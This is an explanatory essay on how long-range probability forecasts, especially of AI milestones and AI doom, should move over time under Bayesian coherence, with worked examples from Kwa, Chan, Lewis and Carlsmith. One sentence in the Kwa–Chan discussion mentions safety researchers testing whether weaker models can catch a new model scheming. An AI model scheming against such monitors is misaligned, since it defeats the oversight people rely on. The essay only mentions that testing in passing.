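# When a long-range forecast should move: coherent updating on distant milestones and how to test it

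## What it means for a probability to be coherent over time

Long-range forecasters assign probabilities to events that may be years away, such as a change of government, a treaty, or the first general AI system, and revise them as evidence comes in. Until the event happens or its deadline passes, nobody can score the forecast against an outcome. Evaluators can examine only the probability and whether and how it changes over time.

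Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some AI milestone will be reached by the end of 2032. Then a result she has been waiting months for arrives, such as a new model's good score on a very hard test, and the next morning she still says 30%. Is anything wrong?

That depends on how strong the score is as evidence, which the forecaster can work out with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70. The forecaster estimates how probable a good score was if the milestone will arrive in time, and how probable it was if the milestone will not. She divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplies her old odds by that ratio to get her new odds.

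Suppose she thought a good score was 80% likely if the milestone is coming by 2032 and 40% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a good score moves the odds from 30:70 to 60:70 and raises her probability to about 46%. A bad score would have had probabilities of 20% and 60%, a ratio of one third, and would have lowered her probability to 12.5%. If those were her views, staying at 30% after a good score is a mistake. If she instead thought a good score was 80% likely either way, the ratio is 1 and 30% is right. Even a result she gave one chance in a hundred should not change her forecast if she gave it that same chance whether or not the milestone is coming by 2032.

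### Why the average revision must be zero

On the evening before the score comes out, the forecaster's own numbers imply that the chance of a good score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. So there is a 52% chance that her forecast will rise to 46% and a 48% chance that it will fall to 12.5%. The probability-weighted average of the two is 30%, the same as her current forecast.

This is no accident of the numbers. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not appear,

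P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named the result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A short entry with the same title on the forum LessWrong gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

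Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. A judge who can foresee that every possible observation will raise his probability of guilt should have raised it already, or else some of those observations aren't evidence of guilt. A forecaster of AI milestones can make the same mistake by treating a good score as a sign that progress is fast and a bad one as a sign that the breakthrough must be due.

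The equation also constrains a forecast that stays at 30%. When the evidence has only two possible outcomes, the size of the upward revision times its chance must equal the size of the downward revision times its chance, so if one revision is zero, the other must be too. A forecaster who stays at 30% after a good score is therefore coherent only if she would also have stayed at 30% after a bad one, rather than dropping to, say, 20%.

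The same rule applies to everything she may learn later, not only to one score. Statisticians call a series a martingale if its expected next value, given all that the forecaster knows now, equals its present value. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) gives the general construction, in which the expected value of any uncertain quantity, recomputed each time information arrives, forms a martingale. For a yes-or-no event, the quantity is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability.

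This requires that the forecaster intend to keep updating by Bayes' rule without forgetting what she knew, and it applies only to her own expectation. If she has badly misjudged how likely good scores are, her forecasts may drift in a direction that a better-informed observer could have foreseen, even though her probabilities are consistent with one another.

The constraint is also weaker than people tend to assume. It fixes the mean of the future forecast but, as Gregory Lewis stresses in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, nothing else about the distribution. For example, a 95% chance of rising by one point balances a 5% chance of falling by nineteen, so a coherent forecaster can be confident that her next move will be upward.

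*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election if he gets through the remaining three weeks without a gaffe, and who has an even chance of committing one each week. (The heading of the paper's table gives the weekly chance as a quarter, but the figures in it are those for a half.) An observer starts with a 1/8 probability that he will win. If he commits no gaffes, she raises it to 1/4 after the first week, then to 1/2, then to 1. At each step there was an even chance that her probability would fall to zero instead, so the average over all the paths is 1/8 in every week. Someone who looked only at the path without gaffes would see her raise her forecast every week, and might ask why she didn't predict the win sooner.

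### How much movement to expect

So the expected revision is zero. The expected size of the revisions is another matter, and here coherence has something quite exact to offer.

Augenblick and Rabin measure how much a forecaster changes her mind by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. They call the sum movement. Uncertainty they measure by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.21 at 30%, and zero once the answer is in. Now take a single revision from p to q and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared revision. Multiplying out gives

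(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

When the forecaster states p, the factor (2p − 1) is fixed, and the expected value of (p − q) is zero because her forecasts form a martingale. The right side, (2p − 1)(p − q), is therefore zero on average, so the expected squared revision equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the forecast today is p, uncertainty starts at p(1 − p) and reaches zero when the question resolves, so the falls in uncertainty sum to p(1 − p). The forecast's expected movement until resolution, measured as the sum of its squared revisions, is therefore also p(1 − p).

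A shorter derivation uses variances. An event of probability p has variance p(1−p), and the variances of the separate revisions must add up to that amount, as Thomas Kwa points out in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. The identity is older than any of these works; Augenblick and Rabin trace it to a 1977 footnote by Mertens and Zamir. *MQTransformer* (2020), which presents a neural network for forecasting many periods ahead, restates the identity and compares models by how much more their forecasts fluctuate than it implies.

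Augenblick and Rabin illustrate coherence over time with two fair coins tossed one after the other. An observer gives her probability that both will land heads, starting at 1/4 because the four possible sequences are equally likely.

| Tosses | Path of the forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
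| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 12/16 divided by four, or 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4. This average does not depend on how the information arrives. If the observer sees both coins at once, her probability jumps from 1/4 to 1 a quarter of the time (movement 9/16) and from 1/4 to 0 otherwise (movement 1/16), and the average is again 3/16.

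Movement has to be measured by summing the squared changes in the forecast. If it were the sum of the absolute changes, a forecaster could reach any total by making many tiny moves back and forth, while remaining coherent.

For the forecaster at 30%, then, expected movement until the question resolves is 0.21, but the identity does not determine when that movement should happen. She could move in steps of five points, in which case she should expect to make 84 of them before she reaches 0% or 100%. Or she could stay at 30% until the last day and then jump to 100% with probability 0.3 (a movement of 0.49) or to 0% with probability 0.7 (a movement of 0.09), which also gives an expected movement of 0.21.

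This matters a good deal for questions with distant deadlines, because a forecast may be years from resolving and the identity then applies only to the stretch that has passed. Over any such stretch, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over the same stretch. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples an observer starts at 50% and receives two signals, each of which points the right way three times in four. She ends at 90%, 50% or 10%. Her expected movement is 0.10, well short of the 0.25 that she expects by the time she knows the answer. A forecaster who thinks that the coming year will teach her little about 2032 should expect to move little during it, and a quiet year is no embarrassment to her. (Augenblick and Rabin go on to build a statistical test from the identity.)

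### Coherent, calibrated, informative

Coherence alone doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities agree with one another, both at one time and across time. She is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 30% of the events to which she gives 30% happen. Her forecasts are informative to the extent that they separate the events that happen from those that don't. These properties are easy to confuse, and a forecaster can have some of them without the rest.

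Suppose 60 of 200 questions will resolve yes, and a forecaster knows only this overall rate. She gives every question 30% and doesn't update until the answers are in. She is calibrated, because 30% of the events she gives 30% happen. Her forecasts stay flat and then jump, which is coherent because she sees no evidence before the answers. But her forecasts don't help a reader who wants to know which of the 200 events to prepare for.

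A colleague starts at 30% on every question too, but then studies them. He moves 50 of them up to 90% and the other 150 down to 10%. In the first group 45 events happen and in the second group 15. He is calibrated as well, at both of his numbers, and far more informative. His average squared error is 0.09, against 0.21 for the forecaster who never moved. The gap is 0.12, and 0.12 is also his average movement on the way from 30% to 90% or 10%, as the identity requires. When two calibrated forecasters start from the same place, the one who learns more has to move more. (He could of course have known all this beforehand and opened at 90% and 10%. Then the information would be in his first forecasts, and his later revisions would show less of it.)

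A coherent forecaster can be badly calibrated. Someone who mistakes loaded coins for fair ones will revise her forecasts correctly each time and still be wrong about how often heads comes up. Augenblick and Rabin concede that she would pass their test, because her beliefs are correct for a different set of coins.

In the reverse case, the colleague forgets overnight everything he learned and returns all 200 questions to 30%. His forecasts are calibrated on both days. But if he knows he will forget, then when he says 90% he also knows he will say 30% tomorrow, which no coherent forecaster can do. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, exclude such cases by requiring each forecast for an event to use at least the information behind the earlier forecasts for it. They prove that a sequence of forecasts for one event can be calibrated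 in this stricter sense only if it is a martingale.

Their condition allows the forecaster to use only part of the available evidence, provided that she doesn't later discard what she has used. Augenblick and Rabin similarly note that a person who misses or ignores a signal still satisfies the identity, because her beliefs move as they should for someone who never received it. They are undecided about whether this is a failure of rationality, and suggest that it depends on how obvious the evidence was.

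The path of the forecaster at 30% therefore cannot show on its own that she was incoherent. A series of 30%, 30% is consistent with a forecaster who judged the score worthless as evidence, and also with one who never read the news. She was incoherent only if her path conflicts with what she believed beforehand about the score. If she ignored a score that really was informative, her forecast was less informative than it could have been.

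No one can call her single 30% calibrated or miscalibrated either, because, as Wilkinson and Ferro point out, there is only one outcome to compare it with. If the milestone arrives by 2032, the forecast may still have been sound, since events with a probability of 30% happen three times in ten, and if it doesn't arrive, that was the more likely result. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so Lewis asks for a significant track record over many questions before anyone diagnoses underconfidence or sluggish updating. The choice of collection also matters, because the same 30% belongs with her other AI forecasts, her other six-year forecasts, and all the forecasts she has ever made, and she may be calibrated in one of these groups but not in another.

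### Deadlines, windows and median dates

So far we have assumed that the forecaster answers the same question each time. With milestones this is often false, because people state their views in at least three forms.

A fixed-deadline forecast gives the probability that the milestone arrives by a stated date. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord interprets the views of AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as roughly a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% for anything later. The corresponding fixed-deadline forecasts are 28% by the end of the current term and 63% by the end of the next.

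A rolling-window forecast gives the probability that a milestone will arrive within a given number of years from today. For example, a commenter under *broad timelines* puts perhaps 25% on AI research and development being fully automated in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five.

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, charts the views of two group members from 2018 to 2026 as median dates, because the group has the most past data for that statistic.

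Economists draw much the same line between deadlines and windows. They speak of fixed-event and fixed-horizon forecasts, and *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) cites several attempts to convert the former into the latter. (Wilkinson and Ferro also write of "rolling-event" forecasts, but they mean something else: a series like the daily forecast of rain, in which every forecast concerns a new event and the forecaster learns the last outcome before she issues the next.)

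The fixed-deadline forecast is the only one of the three forms that has to be a martingale. In an artificial example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 is sure that a milestone will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and gives 2030 a probability of 60% and 2050 a probability of 40%.

A forecaster gives a 60% probability that a milestone will be reached by a fixed deadline, the end of 2040. If she then learns from a decisive experiment which year it will be reached, her forecast will move to 100% or 0%. Before the experiment, she gives the first outcome a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance, so the probability-weighted average of her possible new forecasts is 60%.

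If she is instead asked for the probability of arrival within three years, her answer can jump even though she learns nothing new. At the end of 2026, she gives a 0% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. At the end of 2027, she gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. She could have announced this jump a year ahead, but it is not incoherent, because the two probabilities are for different deadlines.

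A forecaster's median date for a milestone is 2030. After a decisive experiment, it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2050 with probability 40%, which averages to 2038. She therefore expects her median to move eight years later, yet she has no reason to move it now. A median is a quantile, a point that cuts a distribution at a given share of its probability, and quantiles do not obey the law of iterated expectations, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026), an econometrics paper, notes in passing. Her mean date does obey that law, since it is 2038 both before the experiment and on average after it. But a forecaster who gives any weight to "never" has no finite mean date, and even a finite mean has no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values can be highly probable for a coherent person if the possible outcomes lie far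 enough apart. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which is why p(1−p) can limit its expected movement.

The median also responds unevenly to evidence. If weak evidence lowers the probability of arrival in 2030 from 60% to 52%, the probability of arrival by 2040 also falls by eight points, but the median date doesn't move. If a little more evidence then lowers the probability of arrival in 2030 to 48%, the median jumps twenty years, to 2050. Someone who saw only the medians would conclude that the forecaster had ignored the first piece of evidence and overreacted to the second.

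When a forecaster publishes her whole distribution over dates, the remedy is to choose one deadline and read its probability from every edition. Wilkinson and Ferro credit an earlier paper by Mitchell with the idea that, for a calibrated sequence of forecasts, the probabilities assigned to a fixed event form a martingale. These probabilities can't be extracted if the forecaster has published only medians.

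## The case that an unmoved forecast is a warning sign

A forecast that stays at 30% doesn't violate coherence, but it can still be improbable. At 30%, a coherent forecaster expects a movement of 0.21 by the time the question resolves. If her forecast hasn't moved after several years, either she expects all the movement to come later or she has missed some of the available evidence. People who treat an unmoved forecast as a warning sign think the second explanation is usually more likely for questions about AI.

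### How many small revisions to expect

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a forecaster's "p(doom)", her probability that humanity will not survive AI. Suppose it starts at 50% and moves one point at a time, up or down with equal chance, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Either end is only 50 points away, but the forecast often reverses direction, so it takes an average of 50², or 2,500, moves to reach one. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, she should make four or five one-point revisions a week.

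Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher who once worked for the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments, showed in a reply how to calculate the expected number of one-point steps from any starting probability p. Each step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to a forecaster's movement, and her expected movement is p(1−p). Dividing p(1−p) by 0.0001 gives 2,500 expected steps from 50%, 1,600 from 20% and 99 from 1%. Larger steps reduce the number quickly because their size is squared. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves in ten-point steps should expect to make only 25.

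These averages can mislead near the ends of the scale. Half of the forecasters who start at 1% will reach zero on their first step, and the average is 99 steps only because a few of the others take a very long time to finish. A short, quiet path that starts at 1% is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The argument is stronger against a forecaster who has stayed at 30% or 50%.

Kwa doesn't expect real forecasters to make four or five such revisions a week, because most don't start at 50% and a few big events provide much of the evidence. But he believes an ideal market price for the question would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. The same arithmetic can be used to check whether someone moves too much. One reader of the post, whose p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks, calculated that he should expect about 100 five-point revisions in ten years, or ten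 a year, and concluded that he was revising too much.

### A milestone twenty years away

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some AI milestone will arrive by a fixed deadline twenty years away. Her expected movement until then is 0.21, or 0.0105 a year if information arrives evenly. The square root of 0.0105 is about 0.10, so her typical (root-mean-square) revision from one year to the next should be about ten points. From one week to the next it should be about 1.4 points, and after five years her forecast should typically be about 23 points from where it began.

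Suppose that after five years she is still at 30%. Her uncertainty hasn't fallen, so she should still expect a movement of 0.21, but now within only fifteen years. The longer her forecast stays at 30%, the larger the revisions she must expect in the time left.

| Years left, forecast still 30% | Expected movement per year | Typical yearly revision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 15 | 0.014 | 12 points |
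| 10 | 0.021 | 14 points |
| 5 | 0.042 | 20 points |
| 1 | 0.21 | 46 points |

Every row of this table is coherent. But someone who is still at 30% with five years left must expect to learn, on average, four times as much per year in those years as she expected at the start, and she should be able to explain why.

Quiet years are more suspicious when evidence tends to come in small pieces. If each piece moves her forecast by ten points and the pieces arrive at random times, she needs about one a year to reach 0.0105. She then has a 35% chance of a year with no revision, but only a 4% chance of three such years in a row. If each piece moves it by twenty points, she needs only about one every four years, and five quiet years in a row have a 27% chance. If each piece moves it by one point, she needs about 105 a year, and even a single year without a revision is almost impossible.

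### Moving late, and in a direction others could foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in much stronger language. In a Facebook post that Gregory Lewis quotes in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, he says a slightly better Bayesian spends her life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". She made the same update years earlier, and her own forecast can wander at random after that. Yudkowsky also criticizes Metaculus, a platform that collects and combines forecasts. He wonders whether predicting what Metaculus will forecast in three years would give a saner answer than its current forecast.

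On this view, an unmoved forecast is often the start of a slow drift. Suppose a forecaster at 30% stays there through a year of strong results, then raises her forecast by two points a year for six years, to 42%. If she thought each time that a rise and an equal fall were equally likely, the chance of six rises in a row was 1 in 64. If she expected the rises, with no chance of a larger fall to balance them, she should have been at 42% from the beginning. Her revisions were also very small. Their squares add up to 0.0024 over the six years, whereas she would have expected 0.063 if information arrived evenly over twenty years.

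Lewis answers that a forecast's likely direction of movement doesn't prove it wrong, but he grants that slow movement in one direction can come from underconfidence or sluggishness. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a post about the same complaint, describes a case in which the complaint is right. If someone believes that one specific obstacle stands in the way of dangerous AI, and that obstacle is overcome, they should update all the way at once rather than gradually.

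It is harder to say what a drifting forecaster should do if she can't name such an obstacle. Yudkowsky's remedy is to jump ahead to where the trend is leading, but a commenter under the post points out that this may be the wrong direction. Suppose she hears one acquaintance after another announce a belief and raises her own probability each time, though all of them rely on the same original evidence, which she has never seen. Her forecast climbs steadily because she is counting that evidence several times, so she should move it part of the way back down. A foreseeable trend can therefore be good evidence of an error without showing which direction the error is in.

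Yudkowsky objects to a long run of revisions that all go the same way, not to small revisions as such. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he advises a reader who meets a little contrary evidence to lower her confidence in a belief slightly and wait for more evidence. If the belief is true, supporting evidence should soon raise her confidence again.

### Why people might stay put

If forecasters do fail to move when they should, there ought to be some account of why. Psychologists have several, which Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, bring together. One is anchoring, in which a person starts from a number already in front of her, here her own last forecast, and adjusts too little. A similar idea, from the 1960s, is that people are conservative Bayesians, who move in the right direction but not far enough. Some people hold on to a first impression even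 after they learn that it was wrong, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Others simply judge their estimate good enough and leave it alone. (The same literature also gives reasons to expect overreaction, since recent and vivid news tends to crowd out everything else.)

A forecaster who has published a number may also leave it unchanged to look consistent, since each revision prompts people to ask why she was wrong before. This seems plausible given how pundits behave, but it is conjecture.

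Another possible explanation is rare attention. Kwa and Chan note that people only occasionally think hard enough to produce a new number, so their forecasts move in larger, less frequent steps. This explains flat weeks quite well, but not flat years. A forecaster who reconsiders her forecast once a year has a whole year of evidence to take in, and in the twenty-year example her revision that day should typically be ten points. If she reconsiders it every year and writes 30% each time, rare attention can't be the reason.

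Atanasov and colleagues studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They counted a forecast as confirmed only when someone actively entered the same number again, which separated forecasters who reaffirmed their estimate from those who never returned to the question. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less skilled tended either to confirm their first judgments or to make rare, large revisions.

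The researchers propose using such habits to identify good forecasters before their questions resolve, and mention emerging technologies as a subject on which outcomes come too late to help. Their proposal is roughly the warning-sign view, supported by data. An experiment also offers some support. Researchers writing in Scientific American report that they randomly assigned about half of their forecasters to an hour of training, and that the trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and forecast more accurately.

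This evidence does support the case, but it doesn't carry over easily to one person's forecast of one distant milestone. Each season of the tournament lasted nine or ten months, so most of the news that mattered came soon. The finding concerns habits averaged over many questions, and a good forecaster may still be right to leave a particular number alone. Besides, the people who made small revisions got their advantage from their first forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues describe a small revision as a vote of confidence in the previous forecast, and for some forecasters that confidence is justified.

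### When the only evidence is the arrival itself

Chan's main objection to Kwa was that the step count can change enormously depending on how the evidence arrives. In his reply under Kwa's post, he imagines someone who gives doom a 50% chance, spreads that chance evenly over the next ten years, and expects no sign of it in advance, so each week she learns only whether doom has come. If it never comes, her forecast must fall from 50% to zero over 520 weeks, an average of 0.096 points a week. The expected number of weeks in which her forecast moves by more than a point is 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that doom arrives and raises it to 100%, and no other week brings a change that large.

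Her path fits the identity. Under Bayes' rule, her forecast falls by about 0.05 points a week at first and 0.19 at the end. If doom arrives halfway through, it jumps from 33% to 100%. The squares of the weekly falls add up to almost nothing, and the possible jump accounts for nearly all of the 0.25 that she expects. So a forecaster can follow the question every day, use all the available evidence, and still go for years without moving a full point in any week.

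If the only evidence is whether the milestone has arrived, a 50% chance spread evenly over ten years has to fall to 33% after five years without it, and a 30% chance spread evenly over twenty years has to fall to about 18% after ten. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest five points may look unmoved for a year or so at a time. But if she still gives her original number halfway to the deadline, she needs other evidence that has pushed her estimate back up.

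Another reader made the more general objection that coherence didn't require Kwa to choose Brownian motion (the smooth random wandering that results from many tiny independent changes) or steps of one point. Kwa replied that he didn't need anything that smooth. The S&P 500 share index has famously uneven returns, but it often moves 1% in a week and moves 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade. He guessed that its median weekly move is still well over half of what Brownian motion with the same long-run variance would give.

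Chan remained wary of this style of argument. He recalled that Nassim Taleb, who writes on risk and probability, had used a similar model of beliefs to conclude that FiveThirtyEight's election forecasts were obviously wrong, a conclusion Chan thought absurd.

### What Kwa and Chan agreed on

The two then discussed the question and posted a joint statement. They agree that a forecaster should move by at least a point in most weeks under some models, such as Brownian motion, but not under others. Frequent small revisions are still expected when movement is fairly uneven, for instance if occasional ten-point events make up less than half of the variance. In the twenty-year example, removing half of the expected movement still leaves a typical weekly revision of about one point. Chan's model doesn't require these frequent revisions, but they add that it almost never describes the position of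 a sufficiently smart agent, who would find some evidence before the event.

They also point to superforecasters, the small group that the Good Judgment Project selected for accuracy. Superforecasters make many small revisions, and rounding these into larger, rarer ones makes their near-term forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues similarly found that accuracy consistently fell when they replaced the exact percentages in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts with coarser categories, like the verbal ones that intelligence analysts use. This suggests that small differences carry information, at least on questions of that kind.

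Kwa and Chan agree less closely about AI itself. Kwa thinks there are plenty of reasonable small revisions to make on the subject. Chan isn't sure that most people should be making them, though he finds it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week. Neither recommends trying to move a forecast by a point a week. Both would rather forecasters think about the problem directly than focus on individual news articles or count their own revisions. Kwa added a note to his post clarifying that he was describing what a good forecaster's graph tends to look like.

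Their remaining disagreement is factual and concerns whether the evidence arrives gradually. One reply in the thread, written before GPT-5 was released, describes fairly persuasively how it might. OpenAI publishes benchmark results, and a few weeks later people can use the model and see how impressive it is. Over the following weeks and months, developers find ways to get more out of it, and safety researchers test whether weaker models can catch it scheming. A year later, there is an open model of similar ability that others can study. A single release therefore provides new evidence for more than a year. Another reader doubts that much of this matters, because he thinks most of the probability depends on considerations nobody has thought of yet, and a forecaster can't update on those until somebody does.

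If the first picture is right and the forecaster's deadline question depends on such results, keeping her forecast at exactly 30% for years is hard to defend. If the second is right, she may go long stretches with little new evidence, and an unchanged forecast would be a poor guide to her skill.

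## The case that an unmoved or steadily drifting forecast can be right

Kwa and Chan disagree about how much new evidence on AI arrives in an ordinary week. But even a forecaster who receives a lot of evidence may have good reason to stay near 30% if she expected most of it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in a 2023 essay about the risk that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe. He noticed that when a new model such as GPT-4 came out, many people who hadn't been worried became much more worried. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But people who already expected AI to improve that fast should already have included that improvement in their estimate of the risk. On average, they should be as worried after seeing the new model as they were before.

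### Progress that is already in the number

Carlsmith works this out for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If GPT-6 turns out scary smart, as she expected, her estimate should rise by only eight percentage points. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall by 32 points, a larger revision because that outcome was less likely.

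A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance can also be right to leave her published forecast unchanged. If she was 95% sure that a new model would get a good score, the good score can raise her forecast to at most 32%, because evidence can multiply a probability by at most one divided by the probability she gave that evidence beforehand. If she rounds to the nearest five percentage points, her published forecast will stay at 30%.

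Carlsmith worries that people don't do this calculation. Someone may say 10% without thinking about GPT-6. Or she may break the question down but guess in advance that a scary smart GPT-6 would bring her estimate to only 20%, which gives 18% overall. Then the model arrives, she finds it frightening, and her estimate rises to 50%.

In principle this could cost her money. Suppose that before the release she agrees to sell a ticket that pays $100 in case of doom, for $30, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. She thinks the ticket will then be worth $20. When the time comes she values it at $50, and she has to hand it over for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on a bet about doom.)

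He thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of doom if those systems exist. So he was in effect predicting that, if faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. On reflection he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

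This assumes that the forecaster trusts her later self. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now for that reason. Carlsmith says that whether to trust your later self is a judgment call. On AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have far more data, and he would do the same if that future self turned out to be less afraid.

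### A limit on how far a forecast can be expected to rise

Carlsmith also says a person should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that her probability of an outcome she worries about will grow x-fold.

Suppose a forecaster's current probability is p, and she thinks there is a chance q that it will be at least xp on a particular later date. Otherwise it will be at least zero, so its expected value on that date is at least q × xp. Coherence requires that expected value to equal p, so q is at most 1/x.

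This proof covers a single later date, but the rule also holds for the chance that her probability *ever* reaches xp, even if it falls back afterwards. Suppose she stops updating the first time it gets there, or when the question resolves if it never does. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) explains the theorem that permits this step in terms of gambling. In a series of fair bets, no rule for when to stop can change a gambler's average result, as long as the rule doesn't require him to foresee the future. So her probability when she stops also averages p, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

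A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance should therefore give at most a 50% chance that her forecast will ever reach 60%, and at most a one-in-three chance that it will ever reach 90%. These limits become exact if information arrives so gradually that the forecast never jumps. *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) analyzes this case. In that case, her forecast has a 50% chance of reaching 60% at some point, although the milestone has only a 30% chance of happening. Two in five of the forecasts that double this way later fall to zero without any error by the forecaster.

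Falls are less restricted. A forecaster at 10% can think her forecast is 60% likely to halve to 5%, as long as it will otherwise rise to 17.5%. The limit on falls comes from applying the rule to the probability that the event *won't* happen. For the forecaster at 30%, that probability is 70%. Her forecast falls to 10% when that probability reaches 90%, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 70/90, or about 78%.

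Carlsmith uses the rule mainly against people with very low estimates of the probability of doom. In his example, someone whose estimate is one in five million should see at most a 1-in-50,000 chance that it ever reaches 1%. If seeing a sufficiently capable GPT-6 would raise her estimate to 1%, and she thinks such a model is more likely than not, her current estimate is far too low.

The rule also applies to people who are waiting for respectable evidence. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom below one in a thousand because she hasn't seen the argument in a journal like *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear in the next few years, and it would raise her estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should put her estimate above one in a thousand today.

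### Predicting the direction of the next move

A forecaster can obey this rule and still have a good idea of which way she will move next. Carlsmith thinks she often should, since evidence tends to lead towards the truth. Someone who thinks an event is unlikely should usually expect to find it even less likely as time goes on. His example is a scientist who doesn't believe in God. God could appear to her in a tower of flames at any moment, and each moment he doesn't should make her slightly more confident in her atheism.

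*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that if a hypothesis is true, the probability a Bayesian gives it after seeing the evidence is, on average, at least as high as before. The forecaster in the opening example starts at 30%. After the score comes out, her forecast will average 39% if the milestone is coming by 2032 and 26% if it isn't.

The theorem concerns averages, though, not the most likely direction of a single move. In that example the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably miss its deadline, yet her next move is 52% likely to be upward.

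Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, uses an election to argue that a rational forecast can move predictably. In January 2022, the Metaculus forecast for Emmanuel Macron's re-election as French president was 60%. A forecaster who agreed had presumably seen more signs in his favor than against, and could expect the next sign to favor him too. If it did, she might move up to 63%. If it didn't, she would be more surprised and might drop to 54%. For her expected forecast to stay at 60%, the chance of a favorable sign must be two in three. If the signs keep favoring Macron, her forecast will climb steadily.

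Lewis's argument is correct, but his numbers make the direction more predictable than it often is. For a favorable sign to have a two-in-three chance, it must be 70% likely if Macron is going to win and about 62% likely even if he is going to lose. Suppose instead that each sign is equally reliable for either result and points the right way 55% of the time. A forecaster who gives Macron a 60% chance then has only a 51% chance that her next move is upward, and a long run of small rises would surprise her. She should expect long runs only when most news slightly confirms her view and rare contrary news overturns it.

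Lewis also answers Yudkowsky, who described a better Bayesian watching the crowd arrive years late at a view she already held. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% to each of ten events, a rival gives 99% to each, and nine happen. Nine times out of ten, the rival sees the crowd climb towards his number and feels that he was ahead of it. But his average squared error is 0.098, against 0.090 for the crowd, because his larger error on the one miss outweighs his smaller errors on the other nine. (Lewis uses a version of the score that doubles both figures.)

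### A small risk that depends on a likely event

A forecaster should sometimes expect her forecast to move *away* from what she thinks will happen. Carlsmith takes his example from Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 8%. A mile down the river, she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that she sees no sign and her probability of dying rises to 10%, although she still expects to survive. An 80% chance is the most that Carlsmith's rule allows for a rise from 8% to 10%.

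He thinks some reasonable views about AI have this form. Suppose someone believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, will probably arrive by 2070 and carries a small risk of doom. She also believes that nobody will get good evidence about the size of that risk until late. She should expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer, and then less worried as things turn out well.

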